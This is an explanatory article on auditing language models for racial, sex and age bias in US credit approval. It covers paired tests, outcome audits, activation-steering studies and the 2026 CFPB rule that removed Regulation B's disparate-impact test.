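# Fairness Audits of Language Models in Credit Approval

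## What a fairness audit of a credit model examines

A fairness audit of a credit model systematically checks whether the model treats groups of applicants differently in whom it approves, what interest rates it sets, and what explanations rejected applicants receive. Lenders have scored applicants with statistical models for decades, but large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are harder to audit. They can process any text in a loan file, including text that reveals an applicant's race, sex or age. Lenders can also use them at almost any point between the application and the decision, so an auditor has to know the path that an application takes.

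### One application, from submission to decision

Keisha Robinson, an invented applicant, is a 41-year-old Black woman who wants to buy a $300,000 house. She has $30,000 for the down payment and applies for a 30-year mortgage of $270,000. With her application, she uploads pay stubs, bank statements and a letter explaining a six-month gap in her employment.

The lender reduces most of this to three numbers. Her credit score, 660 on a scale from 300 to 850, summarizes her record of repaying past debts. Her debt-to-income ratio is her monthly debt payments, including the new mortgage, divided by her monthly income before tax. She would pay $2,100 a month for the mortgage, property tax and insurance, and she already pays $400 a month on a car loan. Her monthly income is $6,250, so the ratio is 2,500 / 6,250, or 40%. The loan-to-value ratio is the loan divided by the value of the house, here 270,000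 / 300,000, or 90%. When this ratio is high, the lender is more likely to lose money if it has to seize the house and sell it.

Underwriting means deciding whether a loan is an acceptable risk. In US mortgage lending, an automated underwriting system usually assesses the loan first. It applies rules and a statistical model to the numbers and returns a recommendation. One such system is Desktop Underwriter, run by Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders. A human underwriter checks the documents, sets conditions and decides the cases that the software could not settle.

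If the lender approves the loan, it next sets the interest rate by starting from the market rate and adding to it for risk. These additions are measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. At 6.85% instead of 6.5%, a difference of 35 basis points, Robinson would pay about $63 more each month, or some $22,500 over thirty years. If the lender denies the loan, it must give her a reason, which it often picks from a standard list ("income insufficient for amount of credit requested").

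### Why a language model's answer depends on wording

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), selects one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Its developers set its parameters, the numbers it uses to compute these probabilities, by adjusting them to improve its predictions on a large collection of web pages, books and other writing. They then train it further to follow instructions. Nothing in this procedure separates the facts of a loan from the incidental words around them. Any token in the prompt can shift the probabilities, so replacing "works two jobs" with "holds two part-time positions", or changing the applicant's first name, may change the recommendation. A conventional scoring model has a fixed list of inputs and cannot respond to a name unless names are on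 that list. Many language-model services also select tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

The instructions given to a model matter as much as the application it reviews. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, gave commercial models real mortgage applications with the applicant's race added. Their baseline model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 2023, recommended worse terms for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. When the researchers gave it the same applications and told it to "use no bias", the gap in approvals disappeared and the gap in interest rates fell from 35 basis points to 14.

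### Where a language model can enter

The least conspicuous job is extracting facts from documents. Suppose $750 of Robinson's monthly income is overtime, and the model misses the overtime line on her pay stubs. Her recorded income drops to $5,500 and her debt-to-income ratio rises to 45.5%. A lender with a ceiling of 43% would refuse her because of the incorrect income figure, even though its underwriting software worked correctly. If such misses are more common with the paperwork of some groups than of others, the lender has a fairness problem in a part of the system that people don't usually think of as making decisions.

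A model can also summarise the file for the human underwriter. The risk here is in what the summary emphasises. Both "six-month employment gap" and "six months' leave to care for a parent, documented" would accurately describe Robinson's letter. The lender may also use the model to produce inputs for a conventional scoring model, for instance by turning her bank statements and letter into an "income stability" grade from 1 to 5. The scoring model never receives her name or her writing, but the grade it receives still reflects any effect they had.

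The most direct way to use a language model in credit approval is to give it the whole application file and ask whether to approve the loan and at what rate. A lender might also have the model draft the reasons for a denial, with the risk that it writes a fluent explanation that has little to do with why the application failed. Peter Idziak, a lawyer who advises mortgage companies, described the lender's difficulty in Sexton (2026), *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*: "You can't just say 'The AI said so.'"

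Finally, a model can talk to applicants, sometimes before they have applied anywhere. United Wholesale Mortgage, a US lender, launched a ChatGPT plugin that connects borrowers with independent brokers, according to *Lenders launch AI plugins as buyers become more trusting* (McNamara, 2026). Bowen and colleagues point out that customer-service chatbots routinely have the customer's name and location. If a chatbot gives Robinson a less encouraging answer than it would give someone else, she may never apply, and the lender's records will then contain no decision for an auditor to examine.

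### Which of these uses lenders have adopted

Lenders do not normally use off-the-shelf language models to approve credit directly. Cook and Kazinnik (2024) acknowledge this in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* and present their experiment as a worst case. Bowen and colleagues also do not expect lenders to use such models directly for underwriting, and treat the task as a testbed for other uses.

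Survey evidence from 2025 and 2026 is consistent with this, though most surveys cover "AI" in general and don't separate language models from older statistical methods. The consultancy Celent polled 106 US banks, credit unions and consumer finance companies in August 2025. Zest AI's *Financial Institutions Race to Adopt Generative AI in Lending* reported that 39% used AI or machine learning for loan decisions, while only 6% of consumer lending divisions had a strategy for generative AI, which includes language models. Another 36% were developing one. Respondents said generative AI gave lenders the most competitive advantage in compliance paperwork, business analytics, and assistants for loan officers and underwriters. The 6% figure is more believable because Zest AI, which commissioned the survey, sells lending software and had no motive to understate adoption.

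Mortgage lenders have adopted AI slowly. KPMG's *2025 mortgage executive research* (2025) found that most lenders and servicers were testing AI in fraud detection, document management, self-service agents and chatbots. *Mortgage lenders slow to deploy AI, despite being a priority* (McNamara, 2026) reported that by July 2026 more than 80% of lenders were evaluating AI tools, but only 17% had any in live production. Expectations far exceed current use. In a survey reported by American Banker on what would change the industry in 2026, more than half of respondents picked credit scoring analysis and AI-backed underwriting, while 43% picked document uploads and asset verification.

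Broader surveys give higher figures. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 54% of financial firms worldwide were at least piloting AI for credit risk and underwriting, and 74% for customer support. Most of this was still pilot work, and the credit figure covers every kind of AI. For the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the two British financial regulators surveyed firms of all sorts, not only lenders. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that 80% of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions had deployed AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy, and 16% used them for automated customer communications. At most 9% used them, or planned to within the coming year, for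 sensitive acts such as approving customer outcomes or initiating payments.

An audit that tests only whether a model would approve a loan would miss most of what lenders do with language models. It has to begin with an inventory of uses, which lenders increasingly need anyway. Sexton reported in June 2026, citing Reuters, that US bank examiners have begun asking banks to map their use of AI in lending. Fannie Mae (2026) requires the lenders that sell it loans to disclose on request what AI they use, for what purpose and with what safeguards.

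### Disparity, disparate treatment and disparate impact

A protected group is a set of people who share a trait, such as race, sex or age, on which the law forbids a lender to discriminate. Robinson belongs to several. A disparity is any measured difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause and whether or not it is unlawful. If her lender approves 60% of Black applicants and 75% of white applicants, that is a disparity of 15 percentage points. It might come from the model, from differences in credit scores and debts, or from who chose to apply, and the approval rates alone are not enough to tell.

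Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected trait or a stand-in for it. If the lender's model recommends an interest rate of 6.85% for Robinson and 6.5% for a white applicant whose file is otherwise the same, that is disparate treatment, even if nobody at the lender intended it.

A model's decisions can differ by race even if it never receives the applicant's race. A proxy is information that reveals or stands in for a protected trait, and Robinson's file contains several, including her first name, her current address and perhaps the college on her résumé. Bowen and colleagues repeated their experiment without stating race, first using names that people perceive as Black or white, then using cities with larger or smaller Black populations. Disparities appeared both times, so deleting the race field from the prompt is a weak protection.

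Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. If the lender ignores overtime income for everyone, Robinson's debt-to-income ratio rises to 45.5% and she fails the 43% ceiling, as would a white applicant with the same pay stubs. But if Black applicants in the lender's market earn more of their income from overtime, the rule will exclude more of them. Whether that counts as disparate impact depends on the justification, such as whether overtime is too unreliable to predict repayment. Statutes differ in how far they forbid disparate impact.

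Cook and Kazinnik call a model socially unbiased if it gives identical responses to identical financial inputs, whatever the signals of group membership. They set aside the wider question of fairness, so an auditor can't conclude from a clean result that a model is fair. For example, a model that ignored overtime pay for everyone would pass their test.

### Three kinds of audit

A paired test submits the same application twice, changing only the signal of the applicant's group. In Robinson's case, the auditor would replace her name with one that people perceive as white, keep every number the same and compare the answers. The test checks whether the model would respond differently to the same file from an applicant of another group, so it is the natural tool for finding disparate treatment.

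Cook and Kazinnik ran a very simple audit. Their prompt described a Black or white man applying for a bank loan, gave his credit score, and asked for either a decision or an interest rate. They turned off random selection in the model's output, so any difference between answers at the same score had to come from changing the word for his race. Mistral v0.3 Instruct, a small open model from 2024, generally set higher rates for Black applicants with scores below 600. But at the low end of the scale, it was more confident in approving loans for Black applicants than for white applicants. An auditor who looked only at approvals would have got the opposite impression from one who looked only at rates.

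A paired test cannot establish how real applicants fared. If the underwriter overrules the model whenever it goes wrong, the model's errors may not harm applicants, and if the extraction step garbled an applicant's income, a test of the recommendation step won't detect the error. An outcome audit compares a lender's real decisions, and later repayment, across groups to determine whether people in one group did worse and whether their credit risk explains the difference. Because it covers the whole process, software and staff together, it has trouble identifying which part caused a gap.

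Repayment is informative because, if a lender held Black applicants to a stricter standard, those it approved should fall behind less often than approved white applicants. This argument goes back to the economist Gary Becker. Bowen and colleagues made a similar comparison by combining US mortgage application records published under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) with records from Freddie Mac, a large buyer of mortgages. Black and white borrowers had similar delinquency rates, and the gap in the interest rates that real lenders charged them vanished once the researchers controlled for credit risk. The language model's gap also vanished, but when the researchers put the borrower's actual race in the prompt, the model assigned substantially higher rates to Black borrowers, which their repayment did not justify. The comparison covers only approved loans, since nobody can observe how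 a rejected applicant would have repaid.

An internal audit examines the numbers that the model computes between input and output. It tests whether they contain information about the applicant's group and whether that information can affect the decision. The first finding does not establish the second, because a model might encode that an applicant named Robinson is probably Black, based on her name, without using that information in its decision. To show an effect, the auditor has to change the internal numbers and check whether the decision changes.

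Cook and Kazinnik, using models that were current in July 2024, measured how strongly race registered at each layer, or stage of computation, and then added a correction (a "control vector") to counter it. The racial gap shrank by a third on average and by 70% in the best case. They looked inside the models partly because they suspected that an instruction like "use no bias" may mask the problem without removing it, which comparing outputs might not reveal. The method requires access to the model's parameters, which a lender has if it runs an open model on its own machines. Cook and Kazinnik expect many banks to do this for data privacy. A lender that rents a closed model over the internet generally lacks this access and has to rely on paired tests and outcome audits unless the developer cooperates.

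## How bias enters a language model's credit outputs

A language model can treat two groups of applicants differently without a rule telling it to. The cause may be the text the model first learned from, the lending records the lender later trained it on, details in an applicant's file that reveal their group, or the way the file is written out. These causes show up differently in an audit.

### Associations learned from general text

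If a model's pretraining text often mentions Black borrowers alongside default or refusal, the model learns to associate them because doing so improves its predictions. Cook and Kazinnik distinguish two forms of this bias. The model may have absorbed prejudice, for instance from social media posts, or it may use race to guess at financial risk that the loan file leaves unstated, as a biased loan officer might. Adding the missing financial information should shrink a racial gap caused by guessing, but do little to shrink one caused by prejudice.

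Cook and Kazinnik found some evidence for both explanations. When Mistral v0.3 received only a credit score and a race, it quoted Black and white applicants different interest rates in 51% of cases. This fell to 23% when the prompt also included income, loan amount and the two standard ratios, which is consistent with the model using race to guess at missing financial information. But when the model received only the credit score and the prompt described it as a white loan officer, it quoted Black applicants rates 31 basis points higher than white ones. When the prompt described it as a Black loan officer, it quoted them rates 37 basis points lower. An applicant's credit risk doesn't depend on who reads the file, so this difference looks more like a pattern absorbed from text. Cook and Kazinnik concede that they can't cleanly separate the two causes, and the models they tested date from July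 2024.

Newer models often favour Black applicants and women instead. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, had 18 models rate applications for a $10,000 loan from 0 to 100, with the applicant's finances held fixed. Black applicants scored 0.94 points higher than white ones on average, and women 0.53 points higher than men. Fourteen of the 18 models favoured Black applicants, while Claude Sonnet 5 rated them lower. The differences are small, and Chupilkin does not settle what causes them.

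One possible source of bias is post-training, in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and gives answers people approve of. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models' hiring decisions before and after this stage. Post-training made the advantages of female and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. These results don't show that training on general text is harmless. Before post-training, qualifications also had almost no effect on the models' choices, so the models were hardly making hiring decisions at all.

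Bias already present in a vendor's model would show up in a paired test run before the lender does any training. The gap between the paired results may change in size or direction when the lender switches to another vendor's model. If it does, the lender's own data cannot be the whole explanation.

### Past lending records and selective labels

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task. A lender that fine-tunes a model on its past applications must choose what the model predicts. If the lender chooses the underwriters' decisions, the model learns to imitate them, including any stricter standard the underwriters applied to one group. If the lender chooses repayment, it can observe the outcome only for applicants it approved, a problem known as selective labels.

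A hypothetical example shows how this distorts the records. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants with credit scores near 660 applied to Robinson's lender, and 12 in each group would have defaulted if given loans. The lender approved 80 white applicants but only 20 Black applicants, all with unusually large savings. Eight of the white borrowers and one of the Black borrowers defaulted, so the archive shows default rates of 10% and 5%, although the two groups of applicants were equally risky. A model trained on it could learn that Black applicants at this score are half as risky as white applicants. It would also have been trained on only 20 Black borrowers, none with ordinary savings. If the lender had instead screened white applicants more strictly, the records would have made them look less risky, so an auditor can't assume which group selective labels favour.

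The missing outcomes also undermine the audit. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) warns that testing a model on a different population from the one it will serve can be highly misleading, particularly for measures of fairness. Lenders have long used reject inference to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid. In the version described in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), a simple statistical model labels the rejected applicants it is most confident about, and the lender adds more presumed defaulters than presumed good payers to the training data. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that an approach of this kind improved a scoring model on real credit data. But the added labels are still only estimates from a model trained on approved borrowers. An auditor should ask which outcomes the lender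 observed and which it estimated, and whether the share of estimates differs between groups.

There is less evidence on language models than on conventional scoring models. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, fine-tuned language models on full sets of records, including those of 30,000 credit customers. This worked substantially better than putting a few examples in the prompt, but it was not significantly fairer than conventional methods in any comparison. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, found that a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned for finance still denied mortgage applications more often when the property was in a minority neighbourhood.

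To detect bias from lending records, an auditor needs both the model in use and the version from before fine-tuning. If a gap between applicant groups appears only in the model in use, it probably comes from the lender's records or training procedure.

### Names, cities and other proxies

A model that associates race with risk can act on that association only if something in the applicant's file signals race. Some names signal it more clearly than others. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) tested how two commercial models classified 2,000 US voters by race, with 500 voters from each of four groups. Given full names, Google's Gemini labelled 92% of the voters, with 80% accuracy, while Anthropic's Haiku labelled only 54%, with 90% accuracy. Given each voter's county as well, Gemini was slightly more accurate, but Haiku labelled only 31%. A model that doesn't state someone's race may therefore still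 be able to infer it.

Black voters were harder to identify. Of those it labelled, Gemini classified about 43% correctly from the first name alone and 32% from the surname alone, compared with 25% expected from random guessing among four groups. The name Keisha Robinson is a stronger signal of race than many Black applicants' names. A test that uses names that reveal little about race may miss a disparity that appears when the file also contains a city, a college and a letter.

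Cook and Kazinnik replaced the applicant's race with a college, telling their models that the applicant had attended either Howard University, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young University, where fewer than 1% of students identify as Black. Even with full financial details, the five models quoted different rates for the two colleges in 7% to 51% of applications, with average gaps of 1 to 16 basis points. The researchers also measured the race signal inside Mistral word by word and found it near zero across most of the sentence, with a sharp peak at the university's name. The comparison mixes race with religion, which is also a protected trait in US lending, because nearly all Brigham Young students belong to the Latter-day Saint church.

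Even the applicant's English can act as a proxy. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives the example of an applicant with a credit score of 584 who wants to borrow $3,064. The model approved the application when it was in flawless English but rejected a version with the same finances and frequent grammatical errors. The excerpted reasoning gave the credit score as the reason for the rejection. One example cannot establish how common this bias is, but it could hurt people who learned English as adults, and a lender would not catch it by deleting names and addresses.

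An auditor can remove race from the prompt, then also remove proxies for it, such as surname and city. If the gap between racial groups remains after the first step but shrinks after the second, that is a sign of proxy bias. It helps to remove the proxies one at a time and then together, because a surname and a city may reveal more about race in combination than either does alone.

### How the application is written out

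Lenders keep applications in tables, and each row has to become text before a language model can read it. Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *Accept or Deny?*, tested whether the format of that text matters. They wrote out 614 loan records from Ghana, 1,000 from Germany and 1,451 from the United States in seven formats each. These included JSON, a common data format ("age: 32, sex: female"), a plain list, short statements ("The age is 32. The sex is female.") and prose ("A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan"). The other versions joined the fields with commas or used code for web pages or typeset tables.

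Azime and colleagues tested ten open models from 2024 or earlier, two of them fine-tuned for finance. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The best format varied by dataset, with prose and the comma-joined version giving the best results for Ghana, and lists or short statements working better for the German records. With JSON, none of the models beat logistic regression, a standard statistical method that lenders have used for decades, and many gave nearly every applicant the same answer. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by 4.9% to 59.6%.

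The study compared approval rates for men and women, both overall and among applicants whose recorded outcome was good. The gap among applicants with good outcomes reached 16 percentage points for a finance-tuned model on the German data and 17 points for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-27B on the US data, both in JSON format. The gaps varied with the format, and formats that improved accuracy sometimes widened them. On the Ghanaian data, some formats still produced gaps above 10 points after the models were given eight worked examples, split evenly between men and women.

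These fairness figures are less reliable than the accuracy figures. Random guessing, which Azime and colleagues included as a baseline, produced gaps of 38 points on the German data and 35 on the US data, larger than any model's. Each test set had only about 120 to 290 people, a fifth of its dataset. Llama-3-8B had no gap on any dataset, but a rule that approves everybody would get the same fairness score. The study is good evidence that formatting can change a model's decisions, but it doesn't establish which format is fairest, especially for a model released in 2026. An auditor can easily repeat the test by writing the same applications in two or three formats and checking whether the gap between groups changes.

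Information missing from the text may matter more than the text's format. In an experiment on school counselling, *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) found an average bias of 0.19 when the prompt described students vaguely and 0.07 when it gave concrete measures. In hiring, Wang and colleagues found that post-training led models to penalise women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more heavily when a candidate's work experience was missing. Both results are consistent with models filling gaps in a file with assumptions about the person's group. However, adding information does not reliably reduce bias. In Cook and Kazinnik's experiment, the larger Llama 3.1 model's average racial gap grew from 13 to 32 basis points when they supplied the fuller file.

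Suppose the extraction software drops Robinson's letter about her employment gap. The auditor can run the paired test with and without the letter. If her rate is 5 basis points above her white counterpart's with the letter and 20 above without it, the missing letter accounts for 15 of the 20. The auditor should also count how often each group's files have blanks, because a model that treats blanks the same for everyone will still produce a disparity if one group's files have more of them.

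### How post-training can hide group information

Post-training rewards a model for its answers, and the people or programs that grade those answers don't normally inspect the model's internal activations. A model can therefore get good grades if its later layers learn to cancel the effect of a name, even if earlier layers still represent what the name implies. Training doesn't require the model to lose this information, which it may need for legitimate tasks such as answering a question about where a surname comes from.

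Several recent studies have found that models' answers can show less of a demographic association than the models encode internally. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) state this pattern in their title, *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) covers models that read images. When a picture left a worker's gender unclear, the models represented florists and nurses internally as female, yet some or most of them answered "male" when forced to choose. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), researchers added a line about the user's demographic group to questions, then compared the model's internal estimate of the user's expertise with the reading level of its answer. The answers showed less of the demographic association than the internal estimate did.

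Post-training doesn't always work this way. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) found that post-training nearly eliminated agreement with openly biased statements but increased stereotyped word associations. In the word-association tasks, where "black" and "white" could refer to colours, the post-trained models were less likely to represent the words as race. In the hiring study by Wang and colleagues, post-training strengthened the effect of race on the answers. An auditor therefore has to examine each model on the specific task.

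### Equal approvals and unequal internals

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications for Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model with 48 layers. Both applications in a pair had the same income, credit score band, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. Only the name differed, chosen from 15 typically white and 15 typically Black names. The model could answer only "A" for approve or "B" for deny.

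The model approved 409 applications with white names (27.27%) and 407 with Black names (27.13%). Its answers differed within only 22 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10. Chance easily explains that split, so the model passes a paired test. It also approved more applicants as credit scores rose, which shows that it was responding to the finances.

Tripathy and Buckmann then examined the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent the text so far at each layer. For each pair, they took the activations at the point where the model is about to answer and subtracted those for the white-named version from those for the Black-named version. They then averaged the differences over all the pairs. The size of this average difference grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. They interpret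 this as a racial signal that the model amplifies and then suppresses just before it answers.

The difference started to grow at layer 24 and peaked at layer 46, but it was about 1% of the size of the full activations at both layers. Most of the increase therefore matches a general growth in the size of the model's activations.

To find out whether the internal difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann used steering, which means adding something to the activations while the model is running, as Cook and Kazinnik did with their control vectors. In symbols, the edit at a given layer is

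h′ = h + d × α × μ

where h is the original list of activations, h′ is the edited list and μ is the average difference between Black-named and white-named applications at that layer. The direction d is +1 to push the model toward its "Black name" pattern and −1 to push it toward its "white name" pattern. The strength α ran from 0 to 40. A strength of 1 adds the average difference that a name makes, and a strength of 40 adds forty times that.

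The experiment steered 100 pairs, in which the model had originally approved 32 white-named and 31 Black-named applicants. Steering the 32 white-named approvals toward the Black pattern in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all of them into denials at a strength of 40. Steering the 31 Black-named approvals toward the white pattern had much less effect, and steering turned few denials into approvals for either group. The difference between the two sets of approvals suggests that the direction of the steering mattered, not only its size, because an equally strong push toward the white pattern should otherwise have had a similar effect.

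Steering the late layers had little effect, even though the difference was largest there. Tripathy and Buckmann therefore took the difference from late layers and added it at layer 24. The difference from layer 46 flipped all 32 approvals at a strength of only 10, which they take as proof that the late signal is more than noise. But this difference is also much larger than layer 24's own, so adding it at a strength of 10 may be a stronger intervention than adding layer 24's at a strength of 40.

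A placebo test repeated the exercise with pairs of names from the same racial group. The internal difference was much smaller, and steering with it flipped far fewer approvals, which suggests the main result isn't just a reaction to any change of name. The test isn't conclusive, because multiplying a smaller difference by the same strength makes the steering weaker. A stricter test would steer by equal amounts in both cases.

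Two other models also treated the names equally in their answers but showed growing internal differences between them. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering worked in later layers and mainly flipped approvals for Black-named applicants, the opposite of its effect in Gemma. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced no reliable flips. At the layers that responded to it, the combined probability of "A" and "B" fell below half, so the model was no longer giving coherent answers. Tripathy and Buckmann also found that changing a model's instructions or lightly fine-tuning it could bring out racial gaps that the standard test had not shown.

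### From strong steering to ordinary use

At layer 24, forty times the average name difference is about 40% of the size of the activations. An ordinary application doesn't change the activations by a comparable amount, so the flips don't show that Gemma discriminates by name in normal use. The paired test measures normal use directly, and its answers differed in 22 of 1,500 pairs and favoured neither group.

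Steering results call for further care because a strong edit can produce the expected answer without recreating the state that the model normally passes through. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered one model to put verbs into the past tense and another to translate English into Spanish. The edits that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the change that occurs naturally when the model does the task. Edits shrunk to natural size had almost no effect. In one of the two models, several other directions of the same size worked about as well as the intended one.

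Tripathy and Buckmann showed that a direction associated with racial names can affect the decision in Gemma and Qwen if the model's activations are shifted far enough along it. Lenders should know about this weakness because a later change to the prompt or the training might trigger it. The finding justifies repeating the paired test after such changes, but it is poor evidence that the current model is discriminating.

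*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that steering is not uniformly reliable, so the absence of flips in Llama-3.1 is weak evidence that the model is unbiased. The model may still encode the information in a form that this edit doesn't affect.

An internal audit is more useful if the auditor starts at a strength of 1, increases it gradually, and reports the lowest strength at which decisions change. The auditor should also compare each edit with one of equal size in an unrelated direction, such as the difference between two counties, and check that the model still puts most of its probability on the permitted answers. It also helps to know how much the activations vary between applications. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) measured this variation in Gemma 3 over 3,000 trials and confirmed that its edits stayed within it. If a name-based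 edit within the normal range of variation changed who gets a mortgage, that would be much stronger evidence of a problem in ordinary use than a decision that changed at forty times the natural difference.

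## Deciding what the audit must answer

Suppose Keisha Robinson's lender ignores overtime pay for everyone, and this excludes more Black applicants than white ones. Until 21 July 2026, federal credit rules treated such a practice as potentially unlawful for any loan. They no longer do, but Robinson wants a mortgage, and a separate housing law still covers her. If she wanted a car loan instead, the practice's legality could depend on her state. An auditor therefore has to establish the type of loan, where the applicant lives and what the model is used for before choosing a test.

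### The Equal Credit Opportunity Act before and after July 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is the main US law against discrimination in lending. Congress passed it in 1974 to ban discrimination by sex or marital status, and in 1976 added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of rights under consumer credit law. The ban applies to "any aspect of a credit transaction". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. According to *12 CFR Part 1002*, they cover both business and consumer credit, at every stage from the application to debt collection. The law therefore covers even a model that summarises loan files without recommending a decision.

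For almost fifty years Regulation B included an "effects test", its name for disparate impact. A practice with a disparate impact could break the law unless it served a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less disparate means. Even if the lender needed the overtime rule to predict repayment, an auditor would have had to ask whether a milder rule, such as counting overtime if the applicant had a two-year record of it, would work as well.

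The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), amended Regulation B to state that the effects test does not apply under the Act. The rule appeared on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July.

### The argument over the statute's wording

The Bureau argues mainly from the wording of the statute. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions and not just to the actor's mindset, and if that reading fits the law's purpose. One section of the Fair Housing Act refers to consequences by making it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA has no such phrase. It forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race and the other listed traits, and the Bureau reads this as banning only disparate treatment.

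The effects test came from the Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the original Regulation B. The Board relied on congressional committee reports, including one from 1976 in which a Senate committee wrote that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB now considers such reports too weak to justify a test that the statute's text doesn't provide. It also worries that lenders who fear disparate impact claims will take race into account when designing their policies, or will avoid new methods altogether. Some commenters argued that the test matters most for AI models because intent is so hard to prove with them. The CFPB replied that the added burden on developers could hinder the use of AI to expand access to credit, and that the choice belonged to Congress.

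Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. One of the opponents' better arguments draws on the Fair Housing Act. Its section on mortgage lending has no wording about consequences either. It forbids lenders to "discriminate" because of race, much as ECOA does, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the section covers disparate impact. The Bureau answers that the Court explained this only briefly, and that the same section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than protected traits. That exemption would be pointless if the section covered only disparate treatment. ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, protect lenders who directly consider a trait such as age.

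Opponents also cited ECOA's provision on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional. This seems to imply that some violations are unintentional. The Bureau thinks the provision may only distinguish degrees of intent, down to recklessness.

The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the change defies fifty years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. Support from the courts is weaker than this suggests. By the Bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have found that ECOA covers disparate impact, but neither analysed the statute's text, and the Supreme Court vacated one of the decisions on other grounds. Two more appeals courts assumed that ECOA covers disparate impact without deciding the question. The Bureau's textual argument is serious,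 but the 2015 ruling on mortgage lending shows that the Supreme Court has not always required a statute to mention effects explicitly.

### The lawsuits

The courts will make the final decision, because they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. On 27 May 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance, another nonprofit and two fair lending consultancies sued the Bureau in Washington, D.C. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they argue that the rule is arbitrary and contrary to law, and that the Bureau exceeded its authority and skipped required procedures. They also dispute the appointment of the Bureau's acting director.

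The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. Written arguments run until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a law-firm blog that expects the case to reach the Supreme Court. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers brought a similar case in federal court in Massachusetts. The National Consumer Law Center, which helps to represent them, announced the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

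Filing a lawsuit does not suspend a rule, so lenders should plan around the amended text. It would still be sensible to keep the records they would need if the effects test were restored.

### What disparate treatment still covers

Disparate treatment remains unlawful under ECOA for every kind of loan, and it can involve a proxy. Under the Bureau's new commentary, lenders may not use neutral criteria that "function as proxies for protected characteristics" if someone designed or applied them intending to help or harm people because of those characteristics. This rule prohibits a lender from marking down certain ZIP codes to avoid Black borrowers, but not from marking them down purely because they predict default, even if the effect on Black applicants is the same.

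Language models don't fit neatly into this scheme. If the prompt states Robinson's race and her interest rate changes as a result, the lender is using a protected trait to make decisions. If only her first name changes the rate, the lender could argue that reading the file is a neutral practice and that nobody intended names to work as a proxy. That argument becomes much weaker if the lender keeps using the model after an audit has found the effect. Commenters asked the Bureau to clarify what statistical evidence is enough for a disparate treatment claim, but it left the matter to the courts. An auditor should therefore report how large the effect is, which signal causes it and when the lender learned of it, and let lawyers judge whether it is legal.

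The ban on disparate treatment also applies when a lender gives a white applicant worse terms because of race. Many newer models slightly favour Black applicants and women, so a test only for harm to minorities could miss a violation.

Regulation B has special rules for age. A statistically validated scoring system may use age as a predictor if it does not count being 62 or older against an applicant. Any other system may consider age only to judge something relevant to creditworthiness, such as whether a borrower's income will fall at retirement. A general-purpose language model that the lender has not validated on its own data would presumably fall under the second rule. If such a model recommends denial for a 67-year-old and approval for a 40-year-old with the same finances, the auditor has to find out whether a permissible reason explains the difference.

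The 2026 amendment also affects chatbots by narrowing Regulation B's ban on discouraging applications. The ban now covers only statements that the lender knows or should know would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected trait. Suppose a chatbot tells Robinson to "build up some savings first" but invites a white customer with the same finances to apply. Its answer to her doesn't refer to race, so the new wording probably doesn't cover it. To find this pattern, an auditor has to compare answers between customers, since each answer looks harmless by itself.

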